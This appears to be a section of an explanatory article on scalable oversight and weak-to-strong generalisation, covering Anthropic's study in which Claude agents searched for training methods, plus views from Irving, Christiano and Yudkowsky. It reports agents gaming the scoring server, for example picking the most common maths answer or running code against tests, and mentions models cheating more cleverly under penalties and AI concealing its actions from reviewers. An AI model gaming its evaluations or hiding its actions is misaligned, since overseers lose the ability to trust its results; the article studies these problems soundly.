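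The title of a December 2023 LessWrong post calls scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation "compatible approaches to the same problem". A developer could first use debate or critics to improve the labels, then rely on the strong model to generalise correctly from them. Fewer mistakes in the labels should help, but any that remain may be the ones the judge makes most consistently.

### AI agents work on the problem

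In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents searched for better methods of weak-to-strong training, using a model with half a billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion. Two human researchers first spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, or 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. The agents could run experiments, share findings on a forum and send each idea to a server that returned its score.

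| Method and test | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Best method from the human researchers | 0.23 |
| Agents' best method, on the chat tasks they worked on | 0.97 |
| Same method, on mathematics | 0.94 |
| Same method, on coding | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best method, on mathematics | 0.75 |
| Agents' second-best method, on coding | Made performance worse |

Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way, so the result doesn't rule out a method that works at that scale. Still, the agents tended to find methods suited to the particular models and data they were given. Anthropic suggests letting future agents test their ideas on several kinds of task while they work.

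The agents made much more progress when each had a different, vaguely worded starting point. Without these, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people had. Making them follow a fixed sequence of steps hurt their progress badly. When free to choose, they often tried a small experiment before committing to a large one.

Some agents found ways to cheat. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. In a task to predict whether code was correct, another ran the code on some tests and read off the result. People caught these tricks and disqualified the entries.

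The server could score ideas only because the researchers had the correct answers, so the agents used ground truth to find methods for training without it. The score of 0.97 is therefore weaker evidence about real oversight, where developers could not use a server to find out which method had worked. The study did show that agents can explore a research question quickly when each attempt gets a reliable score.

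Anthropic chose this problem because it has such a score, which Anthropic says most alignment problems lack. It expects the main bottleneck to move from thinking of ideas to evaluating them. Agents might eventually produce what it calls "alien science", with ideas and results that people can't easily verify. It also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents to evaluate research that is harder to score, which would mean using weak-to-strong generalisation to build a better judge.

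In a later project, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents again had a score to aim for, but much of alignment research still has no such score.

### What researchers now expect from oversight

Irving told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all seem to be training models to have a good character, using some form of scalable oversight, and monitoring the models closely for bad behaviour. Scalable oversight here largely means models supervising themselves as they become more capable. He thinks this combination could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

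Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* shows how broad the work has become. Some 2026 projects test methods for getting a model to use what it knows without human labels, while others test training on easy problems in the hope that the model will do well on hard ones. Another project is a collection of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, which researchers use to test ways of detecting such behaviours. A model that passes an audit for hidden behaviours may still write solutions nobody can follow, so this work complements checkable answers but doesn't replace them.

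Resolution thinks safety research at the AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them based only on experiments. Its founders have an interest in saying so, since they are raising money for an alternative. They don't claim that any of their own approaches is likely to succeed by itself, and they acknowledge that debate would be useless if training didn't lead to honest play, as it didn't in Guan and Hou's experiments.

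Others doubt that any of these approaches will be enough. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions could not align superintelligent AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and described the available fixes for misbehaving AI as "promising but partial". According to the summary published with the lectures, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating, and no fix is reliable yet. A month earlier, he had predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be extremely hard for people to follow. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he expects that people will have to rely on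 AI to review other AI, which is harder because an AI may conceal what it is doing.

Christiano is more hopeful about the near future. According to the introduction to Patel's (2026) interview, *Paul Christiano*, he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. A grader scores a model's work during training, so improving graders is close to the original aim of building a stronger judge. But he gives no current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will work out a solution as they speed up AI research.

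ARC is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano puts the plan's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.
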